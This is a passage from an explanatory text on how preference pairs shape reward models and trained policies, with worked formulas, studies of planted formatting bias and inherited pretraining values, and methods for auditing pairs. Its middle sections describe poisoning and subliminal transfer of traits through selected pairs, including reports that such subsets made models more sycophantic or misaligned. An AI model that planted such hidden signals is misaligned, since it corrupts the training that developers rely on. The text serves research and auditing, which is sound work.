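$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[r(x,y)\right] - \eta\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0)$$

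The last term, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, is the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_0)$ over the policy's own answers, and it grows as the policy moves away from the starting model. The best policy is

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_0(y\mid x)\, e^{\,r(x,y)/\eta}$$

where $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Substituting this back gives $J(\pi) = \eta \log Z(x) - \eta\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$. The first term is the same for every policy, and the second is zero only when $\pi$ equals $\pi^*$, so no other policy does as well.

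In the earlier example, a joke was worth 0.54 points because jokes appeared in 30% of chosen texts and 20% of rejected ones. With a penalty of 0.1, the formula multiplies the odds of a joke by $e^{5.4}$, or about 220. A model that joked in 5% of its answers before training would joke in about 92% of them afterwards. With a penalty of 1, the formula multiplies the odds by only 1.7, and the model would joke in about 8% of its answers.

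If the score is $\log(p/q)$, as in the log-ratio result, the formula multiplies each starting probability by $(p/q)^{1/\eta}$. With a penalty of 1, a policy that started out writing like the rejected texts, with jokes in 20% of its answers, would end up writing exactly like the chosen ones, with jokes in 30%. With a penalty of 0.1, the same policy would joke in 98% of its answers, even though the voters never saw a forum with that many jokes.

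Direct preference optimisation has the same best policy, with $\beta$ as the penalty, so skipping the reward model doesn't avoid the problem. Small penalties are common. In *From Lists to Emojis*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2025) used 0.1 for direct preference optimisation and a starting value of 0.01 for reinforcement learning.

With a penalty of 0.01, the formula predicts a joke in practically every answer, but it describes the best policy, and real training stops well before reaching that. The formula also assumes that answers with and without jokes score equally in every other respect. If every joke instead made a correct answer incorrect, and correctness was worth 0.41 points, as in the earlier example, the joke's net advantage would shrink to 0.13 points. Jokes would then appear in about 17% of answers at a penalty of 0.1. The effect of a penalty also depends on the scale of the scores,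 since doubling every score is equivalent to halving the penalty. Finally, the formula takes the scores as given, but a policy that jokes constantly writes texts unlike any that the voters judged, and the reward model may score those unpredictably.

Best-of-N selection doesn't change the policy, so it can select a joke only if the policy has already written one. If 5% of answers contain a joke, 56% of batches of 16 contain at least one, so at most 56% of selected answers can contain a joke. The actual figure is usually much lower because other properties also affect the score. If the rest of the score is normally distributed with a standard deviation of one point, about 11% of selected answers would contain a joke.

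### A few hundred pairs about formatting

Zhang and colleagues tested how much biased data it takes to bias a reward model. They started with UltraFeedback, a dataset whose preferences come from GPT-4's ratings, and removed every pair that contained bold text or lists. They then added pairs of answers that were identical except for the formatting, with the formatted answer always marked as better. They tested bold text and lists with separate reward models based on Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The models chose the better answer in each of 200 new pairs, which also differed only in formatting. The table shows how often they chose the formatted answer.

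| Share of added pairs | Chose bold text | Chose the list |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.5% | 51.0% |
| 0.14% | 61.0% | 71.5% |
| 0.35% | 66.0% | 74.0% |
| 0.70% | 88.0% | 77.5% |

The smallest addition, at most about 100 pairs, had a large effect on lists because the researchers had removed all other evidence about them. A reward model learns about lists from pairs in which only one answer has a list, and here every such pair favoured the list. The 572 corrected refusals in WildReward had a large effect for a similar reason. An extra 100 pairs would matter much less in a dataset where lists often appear in both preferred and rejected answers. So the finding that less than 1% is enough applies mainly to properties that are rare in the rest of the data.

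These percentages also don't measure how much extra reward a list gets. A reward model that gave every list an extra hundredth of a point would score the list higher in 100% of these pairs, since the two responses differ in nothing else. Testing whether the preference is large enough to matter requires examining a policy trained with the reward model.

Zhang and colleagues trained policies with a reward model whose training data included both kinds of biased pairs. They started from a model that had been trained to follow instructions but had no preference training. The last column shows the policy's length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2.

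| Policy | Answers with bold text | Answers with lists | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.4% | 27.0% | 10.2% |
| Direct preference optimisation, one round | 4.2% | 44.8% | 21.4% |
| Direct preference optimisation, three rounds | 26.9% | 55.6% | 33.1% |
| Reinforcement learning | 22.7% | 46.9% | 28.8% |

A developer who watched only the win rate would have seen steady progress. Training in several rounds increased the formatting most, even though the one-round policy used the same number of prompts. In each new round, the policy writes new answers for the reward model to score, and the researchers reset the penalty's reference point to the latest policy. By the formula, three full rounds with a penalty of 1 would each multiply the odds of a joke by 1.7, raising the chance of a joke from 5% to 21%, compared with 8% after one round.

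Ordinary preference data can evidently have the same effect as the planted pairs, so it is harder to say how much of the increase they caused. In a related experiment with a different starting model, even the reward model without planted pairs led to more bold text and lists. Another team trained a policy from the same starting model, using a reward model with more preference data and no planted pairs, and that policy used bold text in 41.5% of its answers.

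Selection had a milder effect than training. When the biased reward model picked the best of 256 answers by Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the share with bold text rose from 42.8% to 51.9% and the share with lists from 57.1% to 64.4%. Formatting was probably a fairly small part of the score, because nearly every batch must have contained a formatted answer, and almost all the selected answers would have been formatted if formatting had dominated.

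The study also examined a reward model trained partly on votes. Its training mixture of about 700,000 pairs included Stanford's Reddit pairs alongside comparisons by people and by AI models. Bold text, lists, links and an affirmative opening such as "Sure" were more common in the chosen texts, while emojis and exclamation marks were slightly more common in the rejected ones. The reward model's preferences matched this pattern for all six features. Emojis appeared in 0.49% of the chosen texts and 0.61% of the rejected ones, and that gap was enough for the model to choose the version without emojis 85% of the time. However, the study doesn't separate the influence of the Reddit pairs from that of the rest of the mixture.

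### Preferences in seemingly neutral text

Anyone who looks for lists in a set of pairs can find them, but some researchers have asked whether a preference can also pass between models through text that seems unrelated to it. Cloud, Le and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*. They gave a "teacher" model a trait, such as a preference for owls, and had it write sequences of numbers. A "student" model trained on the numbers could acquire the trait, an effect they call subliminal learning.

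The labels on preference pairs can also pass a judge's preferences to a trained model. In *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels* (Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues, 2026), an unbiased model wrote several number sequences for each prompt. The chosen sequence was the one whose probability under a judge model rose most when the judge was told to love a particular animal. Training on these pairs shifted the student model towards that animal, and swapping the labels shifted it away, though the strength of the effect varied by animal.

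Aden-Ali, Golowich and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Effects in Your Data*, showed that a developer can get such effects from existing preference pairs just by choosing which ones to keep. Take an instruction $s$, such as "You really love owls", and give each pair the weight

$$w = \log\frac{\pi(y_c\mid x,s)}{\pi(y_r\mid x,s)} - \log\frac{\pi(y_c\mid x)}{\pi(y_r\mid x)}$$

This measures how far the instruction shifts a model $\pi$ towards the chosen text $y_c$ and away from the rejected text $y_r$. A single pair is only weakly related to the instruction, but a student trained on many high-weight pairs can behave as if it had received the instruction.

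In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) applied this method to votes, so their study is the closest to mined pairs. They scored 328,000 of Stanford's Reddit pairs with a 1-billion-parameter model given the owl instruction, then trained the same model on 15,000 of the higher-weighted pairs. At most seven of the Reddit prompts mentioned owls, and the researchers did not change the voters' preferences. With suitable settings, the trained model put owls into its stories more often than the original model, which did so 0.5% of the time. Training on Stack Exchange pairs also had this effect.

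Only 47% of the Reddit pairs and 48% of the Stack Exchange pairs had a positive weight, so pairs pulling towards owls and pairs pulling away were about equally common in the full datasets. The preference for owls came from how the pairs were selected, not from a liking for owls among forum voters. Builders of mined datasets also select pairs, for example by subreddit, vote margin or time of posting. Those rules don't aim at a particular trait, and it is an open question whether they have comparable side effects.

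Preferences more worrying than one for owls can also spread this way. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) reports that training on selected subsets of Tulu 2.5, a collection of preference data, made several student models more sycophantic or more broadly misaligned than training on random subsets did.

A stronger penalty is not a reliable defence. For Feng and colleagues' Reddit pairs, raising $\beta$ from 0.04 to 0.16 strengthened the owl preference, and some or all of that gain disappeared only at 0.64. This result is consistent with the amplification formula, which covers how a given reward changes the answers it scores, not how training on forum replies changes a model's stories. Feng and colleagues suspect that a penalty favours simple changes to the model, and that a general preference for owls is one of them.

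Transfer through neutral text is also easy to miss or lose. Feng and colleagues trained a student model on 25,800 number sequences from a cat-loving teacher. The student named the cat as its favourite animal 87% of the time when they trained only a very small set of added weights, but 3% of the time when they trained all its weights. With 500,000 sequences, training all the weights worked too. A student from a different model family named cats only a few percent of the time after a million sequences, compared with 57% to 80% for a student from the teacher's own family. In a related experiment with ordinary written answers, mixing in clean answers weakened the effect. *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026), which used paraphrases instead of numbers, found strong transfer for two of five animal preferences, weak transfer for two and none for one. *Subliminal Steering* (2026) notes that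 the effect doesn't occur robustly across biases, models and training choices.

Most of this research studies models that were deliberately given a strong preference. The values that voters and editors introduce are usually visible in the wording, as with jokes or unqualified claims, and the ordinary log-ratio explains how a reward model learns those. Hidden transfer is mainly a reason not to assume that harmless-looking pairs have harmless effects.

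### What the pretrained model contributes

A reward model starts out as a language model that already has preferences from pretraining. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) studied how much these preferences persist in the reward model. They examined ten leading reward models based on either Meta's Llama or Google's Gemma. Each model scored a long list of possible answers to variations on "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?"

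To turn these scores into a measure of values, the researchers used expert-compiled word lists from psycholinguistics for two broad dimensions, agency and communion. Agency covers individual goals, with words such as "freedom", "success" and "ability", and communion covers relationships, with words such as "love", "family" and "friendship". The researchers compared the median rank of each group of words over 54 prompts, half of which asked for the best thing and half for the worst.

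Llama-based reward models ranked agency words higher and communion words lower than Gemma-based ones did. The pattern reversed when the models were prompted for the worst thing, which suggests that the rankings reflected the words' meaning and not just their familiarity. The differences were medium-sized, at 0.40 to 0.43 standard deviations. Communion words still outnumbered agency words among the ten highest-scoring answers for both, with averages of five to zero for Gemma and 3.7 to 2.3 for Llama.

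The researchers repeated the test with word lists for five moral themes. Llama-based models ranked words about authority and fairness higher than Gemma-based models did, while Gemma-based models ranked words about care, loyalty and sanctity higher. But for authority, loyalty and sanctity, the same group of models also ranked the words higher when the prompt asked for the worst thing, so those results are weaker evidence about values.

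Christian and colleagues then looked for the same differences in the language models underneath. In small versions of Llama and Gemma, the probabilities of agency and communion words showed the same pattern, both before and after instruction training. They also used the amplification formula in reverse. If Llama were the result of training Gemma on some reward, that reward would be, up to a constant,

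$$r(x,y) = \eta \log\frac{\pi_{\text{Llama}}(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{Gemma}}(y\mid x)}$$

Words that neither model would ever produce can have extreme ratios, so the researchers weighted each word by its average probability under the two models. "Freedom" then ranked at the top and "Love" almost at the bottom. They compared 21 combinations of Llama and Gemma models of different sizes, and "Freedom" scored higher than "Love" in all of them.

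To test whether preference data would remove this difference, the researchers trained their own reward models from Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B, with identical pairs and settings. On about 77,000 pairs from the Skywork collection, the gap between the two models was widest at the start, narrowed over roughly the first third of training, and then stayed about the same until the end. The Gemma-based model had moved towards agency words and the Llama-based one towards communion words, but the gap had not closed.

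They also varied the source and amount of data. Switching to pairs from another collection, Unified Feedback, made little difference, but the amount mattered more. They tried sets of 13,000 to 106,000 pairs, and it took about 100,000 to largely remove the difference between Llama and Gemma. A third base model, Qwen, favoured communion even more strongly than Gemma, and its gap with Llama remained even with the largest set. Reward models by other researchers still showed a striking gap between Llama and Gemma after training on more than 630,000 pairs, though their training method is designed to preserve some of the original language model's abilities and may preserve some of its values too.

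This is good evidence that identical preference pairs can produce reward models with different values. It is less clear how long such differences last in general. The researchers trained only small sets of added weights, and training all the weights might remove more of the original preferences. Their tests also use one-word answers, which are easy to score exhaustively but give little evidence of how a model would advise someone on whether to move closer to family.

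A bias in a trained model therefore need not come from its pairs. If a developer trains a Llama-based reward model on upvotes and finds that it favours independence over family ties, the voters may not be the source, since a reward model trained from Llama on other pairs might show the same preference. In the format experiments, the reward model that had seen no bold text in its pairs still chose it 57.5% of the time. In the caption experiments, pairs made in the same way led to a preference for short answers on one base model and for long ones on another.

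Changing the penalty doesn't remove the influence of pretraining. A large penalty keeps the policy close to its starting model, which has values from pretraining, while a small one gives more influence to the reward model, which also started as a pretrained model.

### Mixing pairs with opposed preferences

Developers often combine several datasets, and some of their preferences conflict. For example, Reddit voters slightly favoured a joke in place of advice, while Anthropic's raters disliked it. Suppose a mixture contains 9,000 forum pairs in which only one text has a joke, and that text is preferred in 60% of them. The mixture also contains 3,000 such pairs from paid raters, who prefer the text with the joke in 30% of them. A reward model trained only on the forum pairs would give a joke 0.41 points, and one trained only on the raters' pairs would give it −0.85. A model trained on the mixture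 would give it 0.10 points, because the text with the joke is preferred in 52.5% of all the pairs.

That small reward depends on how many pairs from each source differ in this property, so a developer who doubles the number of forum pairs to improve coverage of cooking also changes the reward for jokes. Even a small reward can still be harmful, because with a penalty of 0.1 the formula would raise the share of jokes from 5% to 12.5%.

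This calculation assumes that the reward model can't distinguish the two sources, but it often can. A Reddit post about a landlord doesn't read like a request typed into a chatbot. The reward model can then lower its loss by favouring jokes after prompts that resemble Reddit posts and penalising them elsewhere, in which case the opposed preferences don't cancel. Two people with the same legal problem could get different kinds of answers because one writes like a forum user. An average over all prompts would largely hide this difference.

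When a model is trained on the datasets one after the other, the later dataset can overwrite what the model learned from the earlier one, as in the 2021 experiments where models had to unlearn an earlier ranking. How much the later dataset overwrites depends on what it covers. If the purpose-made pairs used in the last stage rarely contain jokes, they provide little evidence against whatever the model learned about jokes from the votes.

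### What nobody has yet traced from start to finish

The evidence for the full path, from pairs to reward model to policy, comes mostly from ordinary preference data. Zhang and colleagues planted artificial pairs among GPT-4's ratings, and Christian and colleagues used existing preference collections. Feng and colleagues trained on votes, but they chose a subset to convey a preference that the voters didn't have. None of these studies traced a value that a heuristic had introduced on its own into a policy. The earlier studies of conversations and self-consistency cover parts of that path, and the GPT-4o update combined too many changes to isolate the effect of the ratings.

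The rest of the path probably works the same way for mined pairs, because the training loss doesn't depend on where a preference label came from. But we can't tell from the existing experiments how large the effect is after a developer has added other data, other rewards and a final stage of purpose-made comparisons.

A fairly simple experiment could measure how much of Reddit voters' preference for certainty reaches a trained model. A researcher could train one reward model on Reddit pairs as they are, and another on a version of the same size in which unqualified answers win exactly half of the pairs that set one against a qualified answer. Both reward models would start from the same language model, and the researcher would use each to train a copy of the same policy. The effect of the voters' preference would be the difference in how often the two policies give unqualified answers.

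## Auditing the pairs before training

A developer can look for hidden value judgments in the pairs before paying for training. Someone who suspects that the preferred texts contain jokes too often can count the jokes in the preferred and rejected texts, but differences that nobody thought to look for are harder to find.

### From differences to named features

The method that Movva and colleagues used on Reddit's votes doesn't need a list of suspects. It starts by turning each text into an embedding, a list of 1,536 numbers that a model from OpenAI computes so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Subtracting one text's embedding from the other's captures how the two differ, but not in a form that a person can read. To get a readable version, Movva and colleagues train a sparse autoencoder, a small network that has to rebuild each difference from a few reusable parts:

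$$e(A) - e(B) \approx z_1 d_1 + z_2 d_2 + \dots + z_{32} d_{32}$$

Here $e(A)$ is the embedding of text A. The network learns each direction $d_j$ from the whole dataset, and $z_j$ measures how much the two texts in a pair differ along it. On average, only 4 of a pair's 32 values are nonzero, which pushes each direction to represent something that recurs across many pairs. If one direction corresponds to joking, a positive value means A contains more joking than B, a negative value means B contains more, and zero means they don't differ in joking.

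GPT-5 then names each feature by reading five pairs with especially high values of $z_j$ and describing what sets the texts apart, for example "uses emojis". Five pairs can mislead, so it writes five descriptions from different samples. A smaller model tests each description on 300 other pairs by marking which text fits it better, and the correlation between those marks and $z_j$ is the description's fidelity. Movva and colleagues keep the description with the highest fidelity, and drop the feature if that correlation could be due to chance. Across seven datasets, about 20 of the 32 features survived on average. Mean fidelity was 0.33, where 1 would be a perfect match, so a description covers only part of what its feature responds to. The researchers recommend reading the pairs behind a feature before drawing conclusions from its name.

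The last step is a regression for each feature:

$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma(\alpha + \beta_j z_j + \gamma \ell)$$

where $\ell$ is the difference in word count. The coefficient $\beta_j$ measures how much the feature helps a text against a rival of the same length. Without the length term, a feature such as "gives a detailed explanation" would get credit for length. A reward model has no such control and will learn a preference for length too, so an audit should also report $\gamma$. The regressions also test one feature at a time, which means that two features that usually occur together can each get credit for the other's effect.

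### Measurable and expressed preferences

Only the regression uses the marks showing which text won. The earlier steps identify a dataset's measurable preferences, which are the properties that differ within its pairs and that the pairs could therefore teach a model to prefer or avoid. The regression then identifies the expressed preferences, which are the properties that predict the winning text.

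The distinction matters because annotators can't express a preference about something that never varies between the answers they see. Two of the seven datasets, PRISM and Community Alignment, gave annotators the same instruction to start conversations about values. PRISM took its answers from 21 different models, and they differ mainly in tone and in whether the model engages with a subject such as abortion at all. Community Alignment had one model write four answers reflecting diverse values, and those answers differ in content, such as whether they recommend luxury or budget options.

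The same check is useful for mined pairs. None of the 25 features that Movva and colleagues found in Reddit comments concerns refusing a request, presumably because people who don't want to answer a forum post skip it. Reddit votes therefore give a reward model no guidance on refusals.

Community Alignment also records who made each choice. Annotators preferred lists to paragraphs by a wide margin overall, but Movva and colleagues estimate that 18% of them preferred paragraphs. Nobody could find a similar minority among Reddit's voters from vote totals alone.

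### How much the features explain

Movva and colleagues validated the features by comparing them with a reward model that they trained on the same pairs and that could use anything in the text. On average, the features achieved 67% of the reward model's improvement over chance in AUC, ranging from 30% on Anthropic's human comparisons to 93% on Chatbot Arena's votes. On Reddit, the reward model reached an AUC of 0.833 and the features 0.717, or 65% of its improvement over chance. The list of features therefore leaves out about a third of what a reward model can learn from Reddit's votes.

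A second test used explanations that some Community Alignment annotators had written for their choices. A language model classified 60.4% of 5,000 explanations as matching at least one of the four features active in the pair. Four random inactive features matched 33.3% of the explanations, so broad descriptions can match by luck. The 27-point gap is therefore a better measure than the 60.4%. Three outside machine-learning researchers also reviewed 47 features that predicted choices and rated 41 helpful for understanding what people prefer.

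These tests don't show whether training on the pairs produces the preferences that an audit predicts. Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues tested this with a related method in *Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026). They examined Dolci, an open preference dataset, using a sparse autoencoder on the internal activity of the model they were about to train, a version of Llama-3.1-8B. They predicted which groups of features would become more common in the model's answers, trained it with direct preference optimisation, and compared its answers before and after. The predictions accounted for 90% of the variation in how much the features changed ($R^2 = 0.9$) for preferences that ran through the whole dataset, and 58% for preferences tied to a particular kind of prompt. Many of those kinds of prompt made up only about 0.1% of the data, so training may have had little effect on them.

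The audit also found pairs in which the chosen answer complied with an unsafe request, and the trained model did score lower on safety than before. It also became more likely to accept the user's premise on speculative physics questions. Bhalla and colleagues used prompts from Dolci for the main comparison, so the predictions might be less accurate for other prompts. Dolci isn't a mined dataset either, but their method requires only a label showing which text in each pair won.

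### Arena's votes against refusals

Movva and colleagues found that direct, relevant answers and structured formatting tend to win in most of the datasets, but that many other preferences conflict. When they compared the same properties across five of the seven datasets, the preferences in Reddit and Arena were often the opposite of those in the other three. For example, an informal tone helped an answer in Arena, but in PRISM it hurt an answer at least as much as any other property in the comparison.

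The most serious conflict concerns refusals. In Arena, refusing a request lowered an answer's win rate by 31 percentage points, the largest effect of any feature. Annotators of PKU-SafeRLHF, a safety dataset, had nearly the opposite preference, and fulfilling a harmful request lowered an answer's win rate by 34 points. Movva and colleagues read the Arena pairs with the strongest refusals and found that the refused requests were mostly for toxic or sexual content and visitors almost always chose the answer that supplied it.

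They then swapped the chosen and rejected answers in the 1,000 pairs where this feature was strongest, and trained a 3-billion-parameter reward model on the corrected data. Its accuracy on the safety questions of RewardBench 2 rose from 8.9% to 46.2%, compared with 25% for guessing. (The paper's summary reports this gain as 37%, meaning percentage points.) Accuracy on everything else, including mathematics and following instructions, changed by no more than the margin of error.

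The result shows that an audit can find a harmful preference and lead to an easy correction. But the corrected reward model still got more than half of the safety questions wrong, and mathematics questions can't show whether it had started to favour unnecessary refusals. A correction of similar size did have that side effect in the WildReward study. Both corrections also went against what users had wanted.

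### Compressing pairs into principles

A developer may want something closer to a rater's written instructions than a list of features. In constitutional AI, a developer writes principles (a "constitution") and a model judges texts by them. Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Constitutional AI*, run this in reverse and recover principles from the judgments:

1. A language model reads one pair at a time, with its mark, and proposes principles that would explain it, such as "select the more polite output".
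2. A program groups similar principles.
3. It keeps one principle from each group.
4. The model applies each remaining principle to the pairs, voting for one text or marking the principle as irrelevant, and the program compares these votes with the real marks.
5. The program drops principles that don't help to predict the marks or that apply to fewer than 10% of the pairs, and keeps the best of the rest.

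The principles are tested by checking how well a model given only them can predict the marks on new pairs. A model could do well without using the principles if its default choices already matched the annotators', so Findeis and colleagues also reversed every mark in AlpacaEval, a set of 648 human comparisons. Given principles drawn from half of the reversed pairs, the model correctly predicted 61% of the marks in the other half, compared with 34% without any principles.

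Inverse Constitutional AI can work with a few dozen pairs, and it produces principles that anyone can read and dispute. In Chatbot Arena and PRISM, the principle of selecting the response that "is overly lengthy and lacks brevity" predicted about 57% of the choices. However, the 10% cut-off removes rare properties, and a few hundred pairs about a rare property can have a large effect on a reward model. Movva and colleagues compared the method with their own on five datasets, taking the top ten findings of each method per dataset. Of their 50 features, 43 significantly predicted choices, compared with 28 of the 50 principles. Inverse Constitutional AI missed Arena's preferences for unsafe answers and for heavy formatting, but it did at least as well on PKU-SafeRLHF, and each method found things the other missed.

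A list of principles also doesn't determine what to choose when two of them conflict. Clifford, Amir and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction*, gave the same principles to a language model, which judged each pair using the whole list, and to a program that counted how many principles favoured each text. The model and the program picked the same text 73% of the time, where chance agreement would be 50%. When two different models applied a single principle to the same pair, they also agreed 73% of the time, compared with 81% for one model applying it twice. Rewriting vague principles raised the first figure to 78%. A developer who reads "prefer thorough but concise answers" therefore knows less about the data than the wording suggests, because much of the decision depends on who or what applies the principle.

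Vodrahalli, Wei and Zou (2025), in *Learning a Canonical Basis of Human Preferences from Binary Ratings*, had GPT-4o name the reasons behind 18,319 Arena choices and reduced them to 21 categories, which covered more than 89% of the reasons named. The most common were clarity, thoroughness and accuracy. Fifty people then judged why the winning answers had won, and chose "other reason" only 8.35% of the time. But both GPT-4o and the raters knew which answer had won. Someone who knows the winner can usually find a respectable reason for it, such as calling an answer "thorough" when its main advantage was that it didn't refuse. The result therefore shows that the reasons sound plausible, but is weaker evidence that they drove the choices.

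### Inferences that a person can edit

*From Weights to Words* (Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas, July 2026) proposes asking the person who made a choice why they made it. In its example, a student picks Brown University over Penn State. A person would guess that the student likes small classes rather than names early in the alphabet, but the choice alone doesn't let a preference model rule out the alphabetical explanation.

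Their method builds a list of sensible reasons before looking at anyone's choices. A language model reads pairs of options and writes reasons for choosing each one, then condenses the reasons into 10 or 15 dimensions, such as humour or emotional depth for films. It also compares options on each dimension, and a regression finds the matching direction in the embeddings. When a person makes a choice, the program shows what it would infer in plain words, for example that the person likes humour, and the person can confirm, remove or change the inference. The preference model's weights $\theta$, one for each dimension, minimise

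$$\sum_t L_t(\theta) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert\theta\rVert^2 + \frac{\mu}{2}\lVert\theta - \bar\theta\rVert^2$$

where $L_t$ is the Bradley-Terry loss for choice $t$, $\bar\theta$ holds the weights implied by the person's corrections, and $\lambda$ and $\mu$ set how strongly the fit favours small weights and weights near those corrections.

In experiments, 450 people judged moral dilemmas and 449 chose films, each making 20 choices. Using the named dimensions instead of the same number of random ones raised accuracy on new choices by 8.1 percentage points for dilemmas and 6.8 for films. Confirming or removing inferences added another 4.5 points for dilemmas. It added nothing for films, but people still preferred the resulting description of their tastes, so people's approval of a description is weak evidence that it predicts their choices.

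The main difficulty with mined pairs is that a developer can't go back to the people who made the choices and ask, for example, whether Reddit's voters meant to reward certainty. The developer could edit the inferences, but that would replace the voters' preferences with the developer's. The method also starts from reasons that a language model finds sensible, so it would probably overlook a preference that makes no sense as a reason, such as one for comments that refer to other comments. It has worked less well on AI models' answers than on films. The 15 dimensions it found for the answers covered 6% of the variation between them, about a seventh of what the best possible 15 directions would cover, and Wojtowicz and colleagues haven't tested those dimensions with people.

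### Correlation, cause and correctness

In Community Alignment, answers that emphasised environmental sustainability had a win rate 34 percentage points lower. When Movva and colleagues read the pairs, they found that sustainability was mostly irrelevant to the question. For example, one user had asked for elegant outfits for a formal event, and the losing answer recommended renting or buying second-hand to protect the environment. Indifference to the environment seems a less likely explanation, because 75% of the annotators described themselves as centrist or left-leaning.

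A reward model learns such an association whatever its cause, but the cause affects how the model scores responses to other prompts. A model that had learned to penalize sustainability in general would also penalize it when a user asked how to make a home more energy-efficient.

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025), in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, set out when an association in preference data can be interpreted as causal. One condition is that nothing unrecorded influences both which texts people compare and which they prefer. This condition fails, for example, if medical experts ask more specialised questions, get answers full of jargon, and also like jargon more than other people do. Another condition is that the relevant properties occur in every combination. If formal answers only ever appear under questions about work, no amount of data can separate the effect of tone from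 that of topic. Forum votes are likely to violate both conditions, since readers choose their own threads and each forum has its own style.

Methods that rely on embeddings are poor at detecting factual errors. Two answers that differ only in a date or a minus sign have almost the same embedding, so there is almost no difference for the method to explain. For this reason, Movva and colleagues removed questions with objectively correct answers. An auditor of Stack Exchange pairs would have to exclude many of them or have programs or experts check the answers separately for correctness.

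Some preferences are also hard to put into words, as the earlier comparison of written criteria with full models showed. To find out what the criteria had missed, Spangher and colleagues had two people read 50 texts per task that the full model rated highly and the criteria did not. Many were clearly written or ended with a twist, and some stood out for their novelty. The readers could spot these qualities but often struggled to describe them further. Novelty also depends on what else people have written, which a comparison of two texts can't show. The pairs may therefore still contain something objectionable even if an audit finds nothing.

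### A worked audit

Suppose a developer has mined pairs from a practical-advice forum using the rule in *WorldPM*. Most steps in the audit below come from published work. The two proposed here, which no study has tested, are writing the heuristic out as an instruction at the start and comparing the marks with blind judgments separately for each suspicious property.

The instruction should include every choice in the code: "Take two random replies to the same post. Prefer the one with more upvotes minus downvotes, however small the lead. Skip ties." A paid rater given this instruction would ask whether it matters that one reply had been up for a day longer, so the developer knows to check the posting times.

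The developer should next list what else differs between chosen and rejected replies. The forum's records contain some of these differences, such as posting time, length and the age of the author's account. The method of Movva and colleagues can supply others from the text itself. Following Bhalla and colleagues, the developer should keep only differences that have the same direction in both halves of the data. Spangher and colleagues also scramble the text and test whether a model can still predict the winner. If it can, the votes partly follow topic or vocabulary. To check their own audit, they planted false clues, such as a footnote mark on 55% of the popular jokes and 15% of the others, and the audit caught all of them.

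Say the list shows that unqualified answers win too often. In this invented example, 10,000 pairs set an unqualified reply against a qualified one, and the unqualified reply wins 56% of them, which would earn it a reward of 0.24 points. Posting time could be responsible, so the developer splits the pairs by which reply came first:

| Order of posting | Pairs | Won by the unqualified reply |
|---|---|---|
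| Unqualified reply first | 6,000 | 64% |
| Unqualified reply second | 4,000 | 44% |
| All pairs | 10,000 | 56% |

Randomly dropping 2,000 pairs from the first row leaves 4,000 of each kind. The unqualified reply now wins 54% of the pairs, and its reward falls to 0.16 points. A third of the original reward came from confident people posting earlier.

Spangher and colleagues control for unwanted variables by comparing texts within groups, deleting the words associated with those variables, or subtracting the variables' predicted effect from a model's score. They caution that this changes what the data measure. If thorough answers are longer because they cover more, comparing answers of equal length no longer measures how much readers value thoroughness.

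People then judge a random sample of pairs without seeing the votes, names or times, and with the replies in random order. The Kialo and Wikipedia studies described earlier each did part of this. The judges need a written question, such as "Which reply would be more helpful to the person who asked?", and enough expertise to notice errors. If they agree with the votes on 70% of 400 pairs, the 95% margin of error is about 4.5 points. Whether 70% is good depends on how often two judges agree. If two judges agree on 75% of pairs, the votes are almost as good as another judge.

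Overall agreement can still hide a consistent bias. In about 12% of the Reddit pairs, only one reply was definitive, so a random sample of 400 would include only about 48 such pairs. The developer therefore draws another 400 from the 8,000 balanced pairs. Suppose the votes favour the unqualified reply in 54% of these and the judges favour it in 41%, each with a margin of error of about 5 points. The votes would then reward a property that the judges, on the whole, count against a reply. The judges' question also contains a value judgment, but the developer wrote that one down.

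Swapping the marks on all of these pairs would teach the reward model to hedge everywhere. The judges preferred the unqualified reply in 41% of pairs, and some questions, such as whether to mix bleach with ammonia, deserve a flat no. Movva and colleagues were able to swap the marks on Arena's refusals because nearly all of the affected pairs were wrong in the same way. A milder correction here is to remove 640 of the 4,320 pairs that the unqualified reply won, so that each kind of reply wins half of the remaining pairs. If the budget allows, experts could instead mark the pairs one at a time.

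It helps to store the reason for each change with the pair. *Auditing Safety Preference Supervision with Recorded Derivations* (2026) describes a system for labelling safety data that records, for each preference, which attributes it assigned to the two answers, which rule applied and how the rule ranked the results. Someone who disagrees with a preference can then tell whether they object to the attributes, the rule or the ranking. The study did not test whether people find more errors with these records than without them.

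## Testing and correcting the trained reward model

A developer can predict what a reward model will learn by auditing the pairs, but the trained model also keeps some preferences from pretraining. To find out what it rewards, the developer can give it texts and compare the scores. These tests don't require the training pairs, so outsiders can run them on any reward model they can download.

### Scoring every one-word answer

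Most tests score a sample of answers. Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, limited answers to a single token so that they could score every possible one. They tested ten open reward models with the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?", which the later study of inherited values reused. Each model scored its whole vocabulary, about 128,000 tokens for models based on Llama 3 and 256,000 for those based on Gemma 2.

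Two reward models from the same developer produced very different rankings. The one based on Gemma put "love", "wonder" and "hope" near the top, and slurs and words about violence at the bottom. The one based on Llama ranked "freedom" first and gave most of its lowest scores to fragments of code. But it ranked "homosexuals" second to last, and the Gemma-based model also gave one of its lowest scores to a word for Black people. The researchers suspect that such words appear mostly in the rejected texts of safety data. If so, the log-ratio result explains the low scores, since a word typical of rejected texts loses points even in a harmless answer.

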